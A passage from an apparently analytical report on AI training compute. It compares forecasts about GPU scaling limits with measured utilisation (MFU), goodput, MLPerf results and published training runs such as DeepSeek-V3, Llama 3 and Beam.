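Dettmers also applies the general rule that linear progress needs exponential resources. Under the scaling laws for AI, each equal improvement requires several times as much compute as the one before. He expects the same of research, because new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. He argues that, until recently, better GPUs offset these rising requirements, so developers' costs rose roughly linearly with progress. Without better GPUs, costs grow exponentially and soon become unaffordable.

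The historical part of this claim does not match the data. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every six to ten months, or grows by a factor of 2.3 to 4 a year. Throughput per dollar grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year, so spending on chips had to grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.8 a year. Spending was already growing exponentially while GPUs were improving. If throughput per dollar stopped rising, though, spending would have to grow by the full factor of 2.3 to 4 a year, which would bring the financial limit closer.

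Much of the growth came from buying more chips, as the largest clusters show. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s and that the leading developers of 2024 used about 100,000 H100s. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026.

| Period | Growth in number of chips | Growth in BF16 peak per chip | Growth in cluster peak |
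|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | 4.2× | 3.3× | 14× |
| 2024 to 2026 (planned) | 4.5× | 2.5× | 11× |

Better chips still account for a large part of the growth, but their contribution has shrunk.

Larger clusters could also bring too little benefit to justify their cost, even while companies can still afford them. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood takes this view in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026). He recounts how OpenAI released a massive model in February 2025, deprecated it in April and shut it down in July. The model was GPT-4.5, one of those trained on about 100,000 H100s. Its early shutdown is consistent with Dettmers's complaint that scaling brought unimpressive improvements in 2025. But it is weak evidence about training, because a model can be better than its predecessor and still be too expensive to run for the public.

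### How much capacity developers leave unused

Fu's main reply is that developers are far from using the full capacity of the chips they already have. According to Together AI, he puts the MFU of training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 at about 20%. He says MFU is often in single digits for inference, which is running a finished model for users. He expects better joint design of software and hardware to improve performance by another order of magnitude.

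The 20% figure depends on which number format's peak speed is used as the baseline. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* puts the same model at about 37% of the BF16 peak. DeepSeek trained mostly in FP8, and that is 18.5% of the FP8 peak, so the two estimates probably describe the same speed. Both are valid, but a developer who reads 37% will expect much less room for improvement than one who reads 20%.

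The inference figure exaggerates the room for improvement. As SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* explains, memory usually limits text generation, so the share of memory bandwidth in use is often a fairer measure. An H100 generating 30 answers at once in BF16 does about 30 operations for each byte of parameters it loads, but it could do 295 in the time it takes to load that byte. Its MFU therefore can't exceed about 10%, even at full memory bandwidth. Better kernels can't raise that limit on the same chip, but a provider with enough users could raise it by processing more answers together.

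Software can still make a very large difference. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, recorded a 110-fold rise in throughput per GPU in 26 days as engineers improved the software for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X chip. But a gain that large means the initial software achieved less than 1% of what the chip could do. A leading developer's training software is far more efficient than that, so this case is weak evidence of how much training could speed up.

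Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, makes a broader version of Fu's argument in Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*. He argues that several twofold gains can multiply into a hundredfold gain when engineers design the model, the kernels and the chip together. DeepSeek, for example, shaped its experts to suit NVIDIA's Hopper chips, and the resulting model runs poorly on Google's TPUs. Some of these gains raise algorithmic efficiency rather than MFU.

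### Why FP4 can lower MFU and speed up training

Fu counts FP4 training among the gains developers have yet to make, while Dettmers puts 4-bit numbers at the end of his list of one-off features. These positions are compatible, because FP4 could speed up training considerably and still be the last improvement of its kind.

Shorter numbers take up less space in memory and need smaller arithmetic circuits, so a chip can process more of them at once. Only the matrix multiplications get the full benefit, however, so the gain for a whole training step is smaller:

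speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the step's time spent on matrix multiplication in the old format, and s is how many times faster the chip does it in the new one. If f is 0.7 and FP4 quadruples the speed of the matrix units compared with BF16, training runs 2.1 times as fast. An MFU of 40% nevertheless falls to 21%, because the peak is now four times as high.

MFU can also stay high when a model learns less from each token. A competing 4-bit format, MXFP4, needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss, according to NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*. If a run in MXFP4 processed tokens as fast as NVIDIA's 405-billion-parameter test in NVFP4, the extra tokens would cut the useful speed-up over FP8 from 1.9 times to about 1.4 times. MFU would not fall, because the extra tokens count as work the model requires. NVIDIA developed NVFP4, so it has an interest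 in the comparison.

Developers should not simply multiply FP4's theoretical gain by the gain from better utilisation, because FP4 raises the peak against which utilisation is measured. On Blackwell chips, the FP4 peak is two or three times the FP8 peak, so a run at 20% of the FP8 peak would need an MFU of 100% or 67%, respectively, in FP4 to become ten times faster. Korthikanti and colleagues reached 54% in an easier setting, with a dense model in a 16-bit format. Fu's order of magnitude therefore can't realistically come from utilisation and FP4 alone, and would also require faster chips or models that need fewer operations.

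### What a utilisation gain is worth in months

To convert a gain in MFU into time, one can ask how long the usual growth in compute would take to deliver the same increase:

months gained = 12 × ln(new MFU ÷ old MFU) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so raising utilisation from 20% to 40% is equivalent to six months of growth. The table shows the same calculation for two slower rates. The rate of 3.3 times a year is the most recent of the three and matches the rise in peak throughput between the largest clusters of 2024 and the one planned for 2026. At 2.3 times a year, compute doubles every ten months.

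| Change in MFU | Gain in compute | Months at 4× a year | Months at 3.3× a year | Months at 2.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 2.0× | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 20% to 54% | 2.7× | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| 11% to 50% | 4.5× | 13 | 15 | 22 |
| 20% to 100% | 5.0× | 14 | 16 | 23 |

The third row uses figures attributed to Elon Musk's company xAI. *AI Industry Realities and Myths*, a machine-written summary of news coverage, describes an internal memo in which xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, put MFU at about 11% and told staff to raise it to 50% within months. The source is weak, so the row is best read as an example of what a badly underused cluster could gain. The last row, perfect use of every chip, is impossible in practice, and even that gain would be smaller than two years of growth at any of these rates.

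Once the improvement is complete, compute grows at the old rate again, but from a higher level. The developer keeps its lead of about six months only if the software works equally well on its next chips.

The same gain in utilisation saves more time when hardware grows slowly. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that growth in training compute will become three to four times slower after 2027–2029. A doubling that used to take six months would then take 18 to 24, so raising MFU from 20% to 40% would be equivalent to 18 to 24 months of hardware growth. If Dettmers is right that chips will stop improving, the unused capacity Fu describes becomes more valuable.

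Unused capacity may also become cheaper to recover. On The MAD Podcast, where he appeared with Dettmers, Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he considers one of the hardest programming tasks. Together AI adds that people still guide the agents. If agents reduce the expert time needed, a percentage point of MFU that was too expensive to pursue could become worthwhile. Dettmers is just as enthusiastic about agents but doubts that even superintelligence could improve chips or model designs by much.

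### Whether scaling has one or two years left

Fu's remaining argument is that current models are a lagging indicator because developers trained them on older hardware. The dates support this. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on a chip from 2020, and the leading developers of 2024 used a chip from 2022. Together AI noted that when Fu wrote his reply, clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to affect the models people were using. A disappointing model in 2025 was therefore poor evidence about what Blackwell could do. The argument is weaker now that models trained on Blackwell-class chips, such as Reflection's Beam, have come out.

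Dettmers predicted in December 2025 that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", after which he expected further improvements to become physically infeasible. He still considered improvements to whole racks of chips important, but thought they would run out in 2026 or 2027.

The one-year version turned out to be wrong. Models released during 2026 are much more capable than those of December 2025, and construction has continued. SemiAnalysis (2026) reported in November that the American data-centre build-out for 2027 was "largely locked in". Methods also improved, so better models don't prove that larger clusters caused the improvement. But developers can clearly still add hardware.

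The two-year version of Dettmers's forecast runs until December 2027, so it can't be judged yet. Committed construction makes a physical stop by then unlikely, but the extra compute may not be worth its price. Other forecasters expect trouble later. SemiAnalysis considers a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk to the American build-out in 2028. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), Dylan Patel says the ultimate limit by 2030 will be the supply of EUV machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. He thinks it could cap new AI computing capacity at about 200 gigawatts a year. These limits concern how many chips the industry can make and install, whereas Dettmers based his forecast mainly on how little each new chip improves.

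His warning that developers might switch to other hardware, reducing the value of existing infrastructure, has held up better. AMD's best chip of 2025 had 1.12 times the peak 16-bit performance of NVIDIA's, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis judged that Amazon's Trainium chips had become good for training as well as inference, and described DeepSeek's support for Huawei's Ascend chips. Such competition could lower the price of computation even if individual GPUs improve slowly, giving developers more room to keep scaling.

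## Controlled tests of training speed

Controlled speed tests can quantify parts of the dispute between Fu and Dettmers. Engineers train the same model several times, changing only one thing, such as the software, the chip or the number of chips. Few tests isolate a single change perfectly, because vendors usually improve the software and the chips at the same time.

### Software gains on unchanged chips

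*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), from SemiAnalysis, provides the clearest test of software alone. It compares versions of NVIDIA's training software from January to December 2024, each used to train OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 128 H100s with about 500,000 tokens per step. In BF16, MFU rose from 34% to 54% over the year, and throughput rose by 57%. In FP8, MFU rose from 29.5% to 39.5%, and throughput rose by 34%. NVIDIA's engineers had merged more operations into single kernels and rewritten the communication software so that it took up less of each GPU.

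At $1.42 per GPU-hour, the cost of FP8 training fell from 72 to 54.2 cents per million tokens. To get the BF16 gain from hardware instead, a developer with 10,000 H100s would have had to buy another 5,700. That would have cost about $178 million, based on Patel and Nishball's estimate of $250,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server with storage and networking. A leading developer probably gained less from the update, since it may already have written better kernels of its own. NVIDIA also gives the software to all its customers, so nobody gained a lead from it.

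The gains seem to shrink as a chip gets older. Between November 2024 and April 2025, almost two years after the H100 went into mass use, training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 sped up only slightly. This small model needs little communication between servers, so there may have been less to fix.

A new chip starts the process again. In 2026, NVIDIA raised the speed of DeepSeek-V3 training on its GB300, a Blackwell Ultra system, from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU in three months. If the FP8 peak is 4,500 to 5,000 teraFLOP/s, MFU went from 26–29% to 33–37%. The company lists several causes:

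| Change in the software | Gain on DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Recording a whole training step in advance, so the CPU no longer has to start each task, and merging kernels | More than 8% |
| Hiding more of the traffic between experts behind calculation | 8% |
| Faster routing of tokens to experts | 5% |
| Evening out the work of the pipeline stages | 4% |

These gains compound to about 27%, which matches the total. The match is only approximate because NVIDIA also moved the attention step to 8-bit numbers and gives no separate figure for that. The same change can speed up another model far more. The change in the first row of the table made GPT-OSS-20B, a small mixture-of-experts model, train 93% faster.

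Vendors sometimes attribute faster training to software when their tests don't isolate its effect. CoreWeave, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B 2.8 times as fast as it had in an earlier round of the same test, and attributes the gain to software rather than additional GPUs. But it does not give the number or type of chips used in the earlier round, so a difference in hardware could explain some of the gain.

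### Comparing chip generations

The main public test of training hardware is MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. It measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, as MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains. This is a stricter measure than tokens per second because it includes the extra training time needed when a number format makes the model learn less from each token. Entrants in the closed division follow prescribed training settings, while those in the open division can change more.

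MLCommons (2026) published version 6.0 in June, with two new tests, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. NVIDIA entered its newest system, Vera Rubin, in version 6.1, published in November. According to NVIDIA (2026), 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 4.14 minutes, nearly twice as fast as the same number of GB300s, which took 8.03 minutes. The speedup was smaller on other tests, at 1.6 times for two smaller language models and 1.4 times for a reinforcement learning test.

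Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200, the Blackwell system before the GB300, costs 1.6 to 1.7 times as much per GPU as an H100. With running costs included, the ratio is about 1.6, so a GB200 has to train more than about 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to give more training per dollar.

NVIDIA's figures suggest that a GB200 trains DeepSeek-V3 more than twice as fast as an H100. The company reached 368 teraFLOP/s per H100 on this model and 1,298 per GB300 before the latest improvements. GB300 systems were up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems in MLPerf 6.0, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, so a GB200 should reach at least 800 teraFLOP/s, about 2.2 times as much as the H100. This estimate is rough because it combines tests with different software and cluster sizes.

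Failures can cancel the advantage. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, and that the copper connections between the GPUs were unreliable even after long testing. The necessary speed advantage depends on the goodput of both systems:

necessary speed-up = 1.6 × H100 goodput ÷ GB200 goodput

For example, if goodput were 90% on H100s and 70% on GB200s, the GB200 would have to be 2.1 times as fast, which is nearly all of its estimated lead. Developers have since trained large models on Blackwell chips, so they have evidently overcome the worst of these problems.

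Power draw also affects how fast a chip runs. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of statements from the entrants, includes a comparison by KRAI, a British benchmarking company. KRAI fine-tuned the same model on equal numbers of two closely related NVIDIA chips, the GH200 and the H200. The GH200s took 30–35% longer, which KRAI largely attributes to their lower power draw of about 510 watts each, compared with about 700 for the H200s.

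### How much speed added chips bring

Two entries with the same model and the same type of chip make it possible to calculate the return on a larger cluster:

scaling efficiency = (time on fewer chips ÷ time on more chips) ÷ (larger number of chips ÷ smaller number of chips)

A value of 100% means that doubling the chips halves the training time. CoreWeave's three DeepSeek-V3 entries in MLPerf 6.0 are the most useful because all used GB300s and the same 8-bit format. The table also includes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin entries and an MLPerf test by the cloud company Nebius. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives only a rounded figure for the 256-chip time.

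| Entrant and model | Number of chips | Time in minutes | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, Llama 3.1 405B | 512 to 1,024 | 244.6 to 124.5 | 98% |
| NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V3 | 256 to 1,024 | 16 to 4.14 | 97% |
| CoreWeave, DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 to 4,096 | 5.54 to 3.09 | 90% |
| CoreWeave, DeepSeek-V3 | 4,096 to 8,192 | 3.09 to 2.02 | 76% |

In CoreWeave's own tests, quadrupling the number of chips made training 2.7 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 69%, and raised the GPU-hours used from 189 to 276. These results contradict the company when it calls them near-linear and tells customers that they can speed up training without seeing diminishing returns.

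The last chips added even less speed than the average suggests. If the speed of the 2,048-chip cluster is 1, the first 2,048 extra chips added 0.79 and the next 4,096 added 0.95. Each chip in the second expansion therefore added slightly less than half as much speed as a chip in the original cluster contributed. This marginal figure is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to expand, because the developer has already paid for the existing chips.

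Efficiency can also be low on small clusters. According to MLCommons, Cisco reported 76–80% efficiency for each doubling of cluster size when it trained models with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. Efficiency depends on model size and network quality as well as the number of chips.

The largest entries in version 6.1, from NVIDIA and Microsoft, each used 10,240 GPUs. NVIDIA ran DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s and achieved the fastest time of the round, while Microsoft used GB200s. Comparing the two entries can't show how training speed changes with the number of chips, because both used the same number.

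In an academic study, *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had already found diminishing returns on older hardware. They varied the model size, the hardware and the form of parallelism. Even with well-chosen settings, returns fell quickly as they added accelerators, so each extra GPU-hour and unit of power produced less training. Some ways of dividing the work that were worse on small clusters became preferable on large ones.

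In all these MLPerf comparisons, the larger cluster runs the same job, which engineers call strong scaling. Developers often give a larger cluster a larger job instead, and this weak scaling seems to lose much less efficiency. When Patel and Nishball increased the number of H100s training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 64 to 2,048, BF16 MFU fell only from 54.5% to 53.7%. FP8 MFU fell from 38.1% to 35.5%, so with FP8, 32 times as many chips processed about 30 times as many tokens per second. For the 405-billion-parameter model, MFU hardly changed between 576 and 2,304 chips.

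Microsoft found the same on a larger cluster. Azinheidarshenas's *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (2026) reports that each training step for Llama 3.1 405B took 1.2734 seconds on 7,168 GB200s and 1.2712 seconds on 8,192. The chips spent only about 20 milliseconds of each step waiting for the network between racks. However, the second cluster was only 14% larger, so the result can't show how much efficiency the system had lost before it reached 7,168 chips.

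Weak scaling also overstates the benefit of larger clusters. In the 70-billion-parameter test, each copy of the model processed the same amount of text per step as the cluster grew, so the total batch grew 32-fold. Beyond the critical batch size, processing more text per step yields smaller gains in learning, so throughput and MFU overstate progress. Strong scaling understates the benefit for a developer that can use larger batches, so the benefit of adding chips in a real run probably lies between the two results.

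### FP8 and FP4 training

The H100 tests also show how much a shorter number format speeds up training on the same chip. Peak FP8 throughput is twice peak BF16 throughput, so the speed-up is twice the FP8 MFU divided by the BF16 MFU.

| Model | Number of H100s | MFU in BF16 | MFU in FP8 | Speed-up from FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 128 | 54% | 39.5% | 1.46× |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 54.5% | 38.1% | 1.40× |
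| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 53.7% | 35.5% | 1.32× |
| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 | about 54% | about 43% | about 1.6× |

Training was between a third and three-fifths faster in FP8 than in BF16, although the chip's peak speed is twice as high in FP8. The largest model gained the most, probably because the chip spends more of its time on multiplication when the matrices are larger. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gain shrank as the cluster grew. Arithmetic finishes sooner in FP8, so less communication can overlap with it and a slow network reduces training speed more than in BF16. FP8 also cut the energy used to train GPT-3 by a third, from 3.63 to 2.46 joules per token.

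There is less evidence on how much FP4 alone speeds up training. AMD (2026) used MXFP4 for both of its language-model tests in MLPerf 6.0. It fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 3.5 times as fast as in its first entry, but that entry used an older chip as well as an 8-bit format. NVIDIA's 1.9-fold gain with NVFP4 on the 405-billion-parameter model also reflects a change of both chip and format. CoreWeave ran the largest public tests of DeepSeek-V3 in version 6.0 on GB300s using MXFP8 rather than FP4.

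MLPerf's quality target gives some protection against a format that harms learning, but the tests are too short to rule out such harm. NVIDIA reports 6,338 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s. At that speed, the 8.03-minute entry on 1,024 GPUs would have processed about 3 billion tokens, whereas Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion. Agrusa and colleagues saw their all-FP4 model break down after about a hundred times as many tokens as the MLPerf entry would have processed, so a test this short would have missed the problem.

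NVIDIA's run of 10 trillion tokens has the opposite limitation, since the model had only 12 billion parameters. Experiments like this suggest that FP4 training is workable at moderate size. They don't show the net gain for a leading model, which depends on the speed-up at full scale and on how much extra training is needed to offset FP4's slightly higher loss.

### Tuning, short runs and missing costs

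Vendors enter MLPerf to sell hardware and cloud services, so they prepare carefully. NVIDIA arranged DeepSeek-V3's layers so that the pipeline stages' workloads differed by less than 1%. CoreWeave says it used its normal production system, but it also checked the chips' clock speeds and temperatures and looked for weak network links beforehand. A developer can do the same for a long run, but this preparation is harder to justify for an experiment that lasts a few hours on a model whose design will change the following week.

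Training settings can affect training time more than the chips do. HPE, a server maker, trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target on a single GB300 rack in 475 minutes. In the open division, it cut the time to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up, the period at the start when the model learns in small steps. Using a smaller batch as well cut it to 50 minutes. The chips were the same, so the gain came from algorithmic efficiency. The gain would be much smaller in a run of several months, where the warm-up is a tiny part of the total, but the result shows that standard settings can make a small cluster look worse than it is.

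The tests are also too short to show the effect of most failures. Microsoft's 8,192-chip system reached the target for Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes, or about 330 steps of 1.27 seconds each. If each chip causes an interruption every 50,000 hours, as in the earlier example, a test of that length has about a 2% chance of being interrupted, while a 90-day run on the same system would face about 350 interruptions. Times and MFU from short tests therefore don't account for goodput.

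Costs calculated from these tests leave out earlier experiments, failed attempts and researchers' pay. At the speed Patel and Nishball measured on 2,304 H100s, one successful run of the main training of Llama 3 405B on 15 trillion tokens would cost $29.1 million. That speed may also be optimistic. The test reached a BF16 MFU of about 54%, while Meta reported 41% when it trained the model on 16,000 H100s with a similar division of the work.

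## Utilisation in published training runs

Developers' technical reports show how efficiently chips work in training runs, but some give model FLOP/s utilisation (MFU), others give FLOP/s per chip, and others give only chip-hours and tokens. Comparing the runs requires converting each figure to a share of a stated peak FLOP/s.

### From GPT-3 to Llama 3

In the 2022 paper that introduced model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), Google estimated an MFU of 21.3% for GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on V100 GPUs two years earlier. Google's own model, PaLM, reached 46% on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

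Some early utilisation figures are inflated because they include repeated work. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) ran a trillion-parameter model at 52% of peak on 3,072 GPUs. Their formula for training time, quoted in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), counts eight operations per parameter per token instead of six because the software ran the forward pass twice. The 52% is therefore hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU), and model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) was about three-quarters of that, or 39%. The 2023 paper also calculates an MFU of 49% for Meta's LLaMA 65B, which processed 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100s.

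ByteDance reported the highest MFU for a large cluster. *MegaScale* (2024) describes training a dense 175-billion-parameter model at 55.2% MFU on 12,288 A100-generation GPUs. With the same batch size on fewer GPUs, MFU reached 59.1%. These were tests of ByteDance's training software, so MFU in its everyday runs may be lower.

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, also a dense model, on up to 16,384 H100s. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each chip achieved 430 teraFLOP/s (43% MFU) with 8,192 chips and 400 teraFLOP/s (41% MFU) with 16,384. The total batch stayed the same size, so each group of chips had less text to process per step, but doubling the chips still made training 1.86 times as fast. MFU fell to 38% when Meta switched to passages of 131,072 tokens.

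### DeepSeek-V3 step by step

DeepSeek-V3 has become the reference point for later models because DeepSeek published enough to calculate its throughput. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The 685 billion given earlier includes an extra module that predicts tokens further ahead. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million H800-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for matrix multiplication.

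training compute = 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

chip time = 2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.59 × 10^9 seconds

realised throughput = 3.29 × 10^24 ÷ 9.59 × 10^9 ≈ 343 teraFLOP/s per chip

This is 35% of the dense BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, but only 17% of the FP8 peak of 1,979.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper by the company's engineers, supports these inputs. It gives a measured speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 GPUs. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.25 days, or 2.667 million chip-hours, which is within about 0.1% of the published total. Such a close match suggests that DeepSeek multiplied a steady speed by the number of tokens, so the total probably leaves out time lost to failures. The 17% and 35% are therefore best read as MFU while the job was running.

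The simple formula also leaves out attention. DeepSeek's engineers included it and reported 385 teraFLOP/s, or 38.9% of the BF16 peak. That figure counts only the useful half of the attention calculation, since tokens don't attend to later tokens. Some software counts both halves, which gives 432 teraFLOP/s and 43.7%. The same run can therefore have an MFU of 35%, 39% or 44%, depending on which operations are counted, even with the same peak.

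Neither peak fits the run exactly, because DeepSeek used FP8 for most matrix products but a higher-precision format for attention. If attention accounts for the extra 42 teraFLOP/s and ran in BF16, while everything else ran in FP8, then at full speed the FP8 work would have taken 343/1,979 of the chips' time and attention 42/989. The total, about 22%, is probably the fairest single figure for the chips' utilisation.

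The engineers also timed the parts of a training step, which took 19.9 seconds in total. The pipeline left chips idle for 2.06 of those seconds, or about 10%. Removing all of this idle time would have raised throughput from 343 to about 383 teraFLOP/s, so most of the gap to the peak must arise while the chips are busy. One cause was communication, which occupied up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processor blocks.

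### How the choice of peak changes MFU

There is no agreed rule for choosing the peak. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the peak for the model's training format. DeepSeek used the BF16 peak for a run mostly in FP8, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, also uses it.

The advantage of measuring MFU against a fixed BF16 peak is that it rises whenever training gets faster on the same chip. But MFU then no longer shows how much room for improvement is left. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that an FP4 run measured this way can exceed 100%.

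Their formula also shows when the missing attention term matters:

FLOP per token = 6 × (parameters − embedding parameters) + 12 × layers × attention width × passage length

The embedding parameters are used only to look up each token's starting numbers, so they need no matrix multiplication. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the paper, with passages of 8,192 tokens, the second term adds 29% to the first. For Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, it adds only about 8%. The formula counts both halves of attention although only one is useful, so the useful addition is half as large in each case. The simple formula therefore undercounts computation the most for small models with long passages.

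### Mixture-of-experts runs in 2025 and 2026

*The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of its first mixture-of-experts models, reports 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters, on 32,000 GPUs in FP8. It does not name the chip. If it was the H100, the MFU was 39% of the BF16 peak or 20% of the FP8 peak, nearly the same as DeepSeek's figure with attention included. Meta called this high utilisation, but it abandoned Behemoth before release because the model performed poorly, according to Lockwood in *llama 4*.

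ByteDance's figures come closest to comparing dense and mixture-of-experts models at one company. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports an MFU of 32.5% for a mixture-of-experts model with 352 billion parameters, falling to 27.9% as ByteDance's engineers added GPUs and kept the batch size fixed. The company's dense model had reached 55–59%. The mixture-of-experts software was still 1.74 to 1.79 times as fast as Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's public training software, so the low MFU does not mean that it was poor by the standards of the time.

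Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, explain part of the difference. The chips must combine gradients and update parameters for every expert, however few experts each token uses, so adding experts slowed training in their early tests even though the useful work per token hardly changed. After redesigning Ai2's training software, they reached 858 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 512 B300s with a 1.2-trillion-parameter model. That is 38% of a BF16 peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s or 19% of an FP8 peak of 4,500. This was a test configuration and did not produce a released model.

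Other developers reported a wide range of utilisation in 2026. The Italian model *EngGPT2* (2026) averaged 21% over about 235,000 A100-hours, a third below its peak of 31%. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), a training system that its developers used for a 423-billion-parameter model, averaged 32.9% on clusters of 128 to 12,288 GPUs. It delivered 2.012 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the largest cluster, or 164 teraFLOP/s per GPU. If MFU on that cluster was close to the average, each GPU's theoretical peak was about 500 teraFLOP/s, half that of an H100. High utilisation is easier to reach on a slower chip, so the higher percentage does not mean more training per chip.

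Reflection's training run for Beam is the best documented of those published in 2026. Its steady MFU of 21% corresponds to about 470 teraFLOP/s per GB300. NVIDIA had reached 1,233 teraFLOP/s on the same type of chip with DeepSeek-V3, but it used FP8 and spread tokens evenly among the experts, whereas Reflection trained in BF16. Even if FP8 accounts for a gain of 1.6 times, the largest in the H100 tests, NVIDIA's figure is still about 1.6 times higher. Some of that remaining gap comes from the model and the cluster, and some was probably recoverable. For instance, Reflection made each step 10% shorter by replacing one small kernel that had been crowding out communication, which was equivalent to adding about 680 GPUs to the 6,144 in use.

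MFU was lower still in Beam's next stage, where the model learned to handle long texts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 13.7% with passages of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Part of this drop occurs because Reflection's formula omits attention, which takes up much more of the work in long passages, so these figures understate how much work the chips did.

High MFU is still possible on a small scale. The *Neurograf v1* (2026) family of Romanian language models was trained on four H100s and reached 48–52% MFU for models with 560 million to 3.2 billion parameters. MFU was lower at 160 million and 6 billion parameters.

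### Time lost to failures and restarts

Multiplying MFU by goodput, as in the earlier check on Beam, gives the share of peak compute that a whole run puts to useful work. Failures used to make goodput very low. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites a run that should have taken 25 days at its MFU but took 57, so its goodput was 44%. Eliminating the failures would have shortened that run more than doubling its MFU.

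Meta did much better with Llama 3 405B. The job stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours, yet more than 90% of the time went to useful training. Hardware problems caused most of the 419 unexpected stops. Unexpected stops came about once per 51,000 chip-hours, close to the rate in this report's earlier examples.

At 41% MFU and 90% goodput, the useful share of peak compute is 37%. This can be checked against the total chip-hours. Willison, in *deepseek v3*, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours and 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 328 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 33% of the peak. Counting the attention computation raises this to 35–36%, close to the first estimate. The slower stage of training on long passages could explain the remaining difference.

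Google has published goodput for Gemini but no MFU, so its figures don't show how efficiently the chips calculated while they were busy. Its engineers trained Gemini 2.5 across several pods of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre, and the chips spent 93.4% of the time on computation, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). When part of the system failed, training continued on the rest at about 97% of normal throughput after a reconfiguration that took tens of seconds. Waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. About half of the lost time came from these reconfigurations and half from rare cases in which they failed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares the 93.4% with goodput of 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained on a smaller scale.

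*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes two long runs on 9,600 GPUs, one training a dense model for three months and the other a mixture-of-experts model for one month. It reports that productive time reached up to 97% of the total. Engineers dealt with 175 incidents in the dense run, or roughly two a day, and 125 in the mixture-of-experts run, or roughly four a day. ByteDance attributes the difference to the custom code that mixture-of-experts training needs. But new code also made the mixture-of-experts run 1.58 times as fast as at the start, compared with 1.25 times for the dense run. The mixture-of-experts gain was equivalent to adding about 5,600 GPUs in the middle of the run.

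MFU can also stay low for a while after a job restarts. Reflection's job recovered from 103 interruptions, typically taking 9.7 minutes to complete its first new step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. Nineteen times, it crashed again before it had fully recovered. The company counts the slow period against MFU, so its average was 18%, compared with 21% when the job was running steadily. Fewer failures would have improved both factors.

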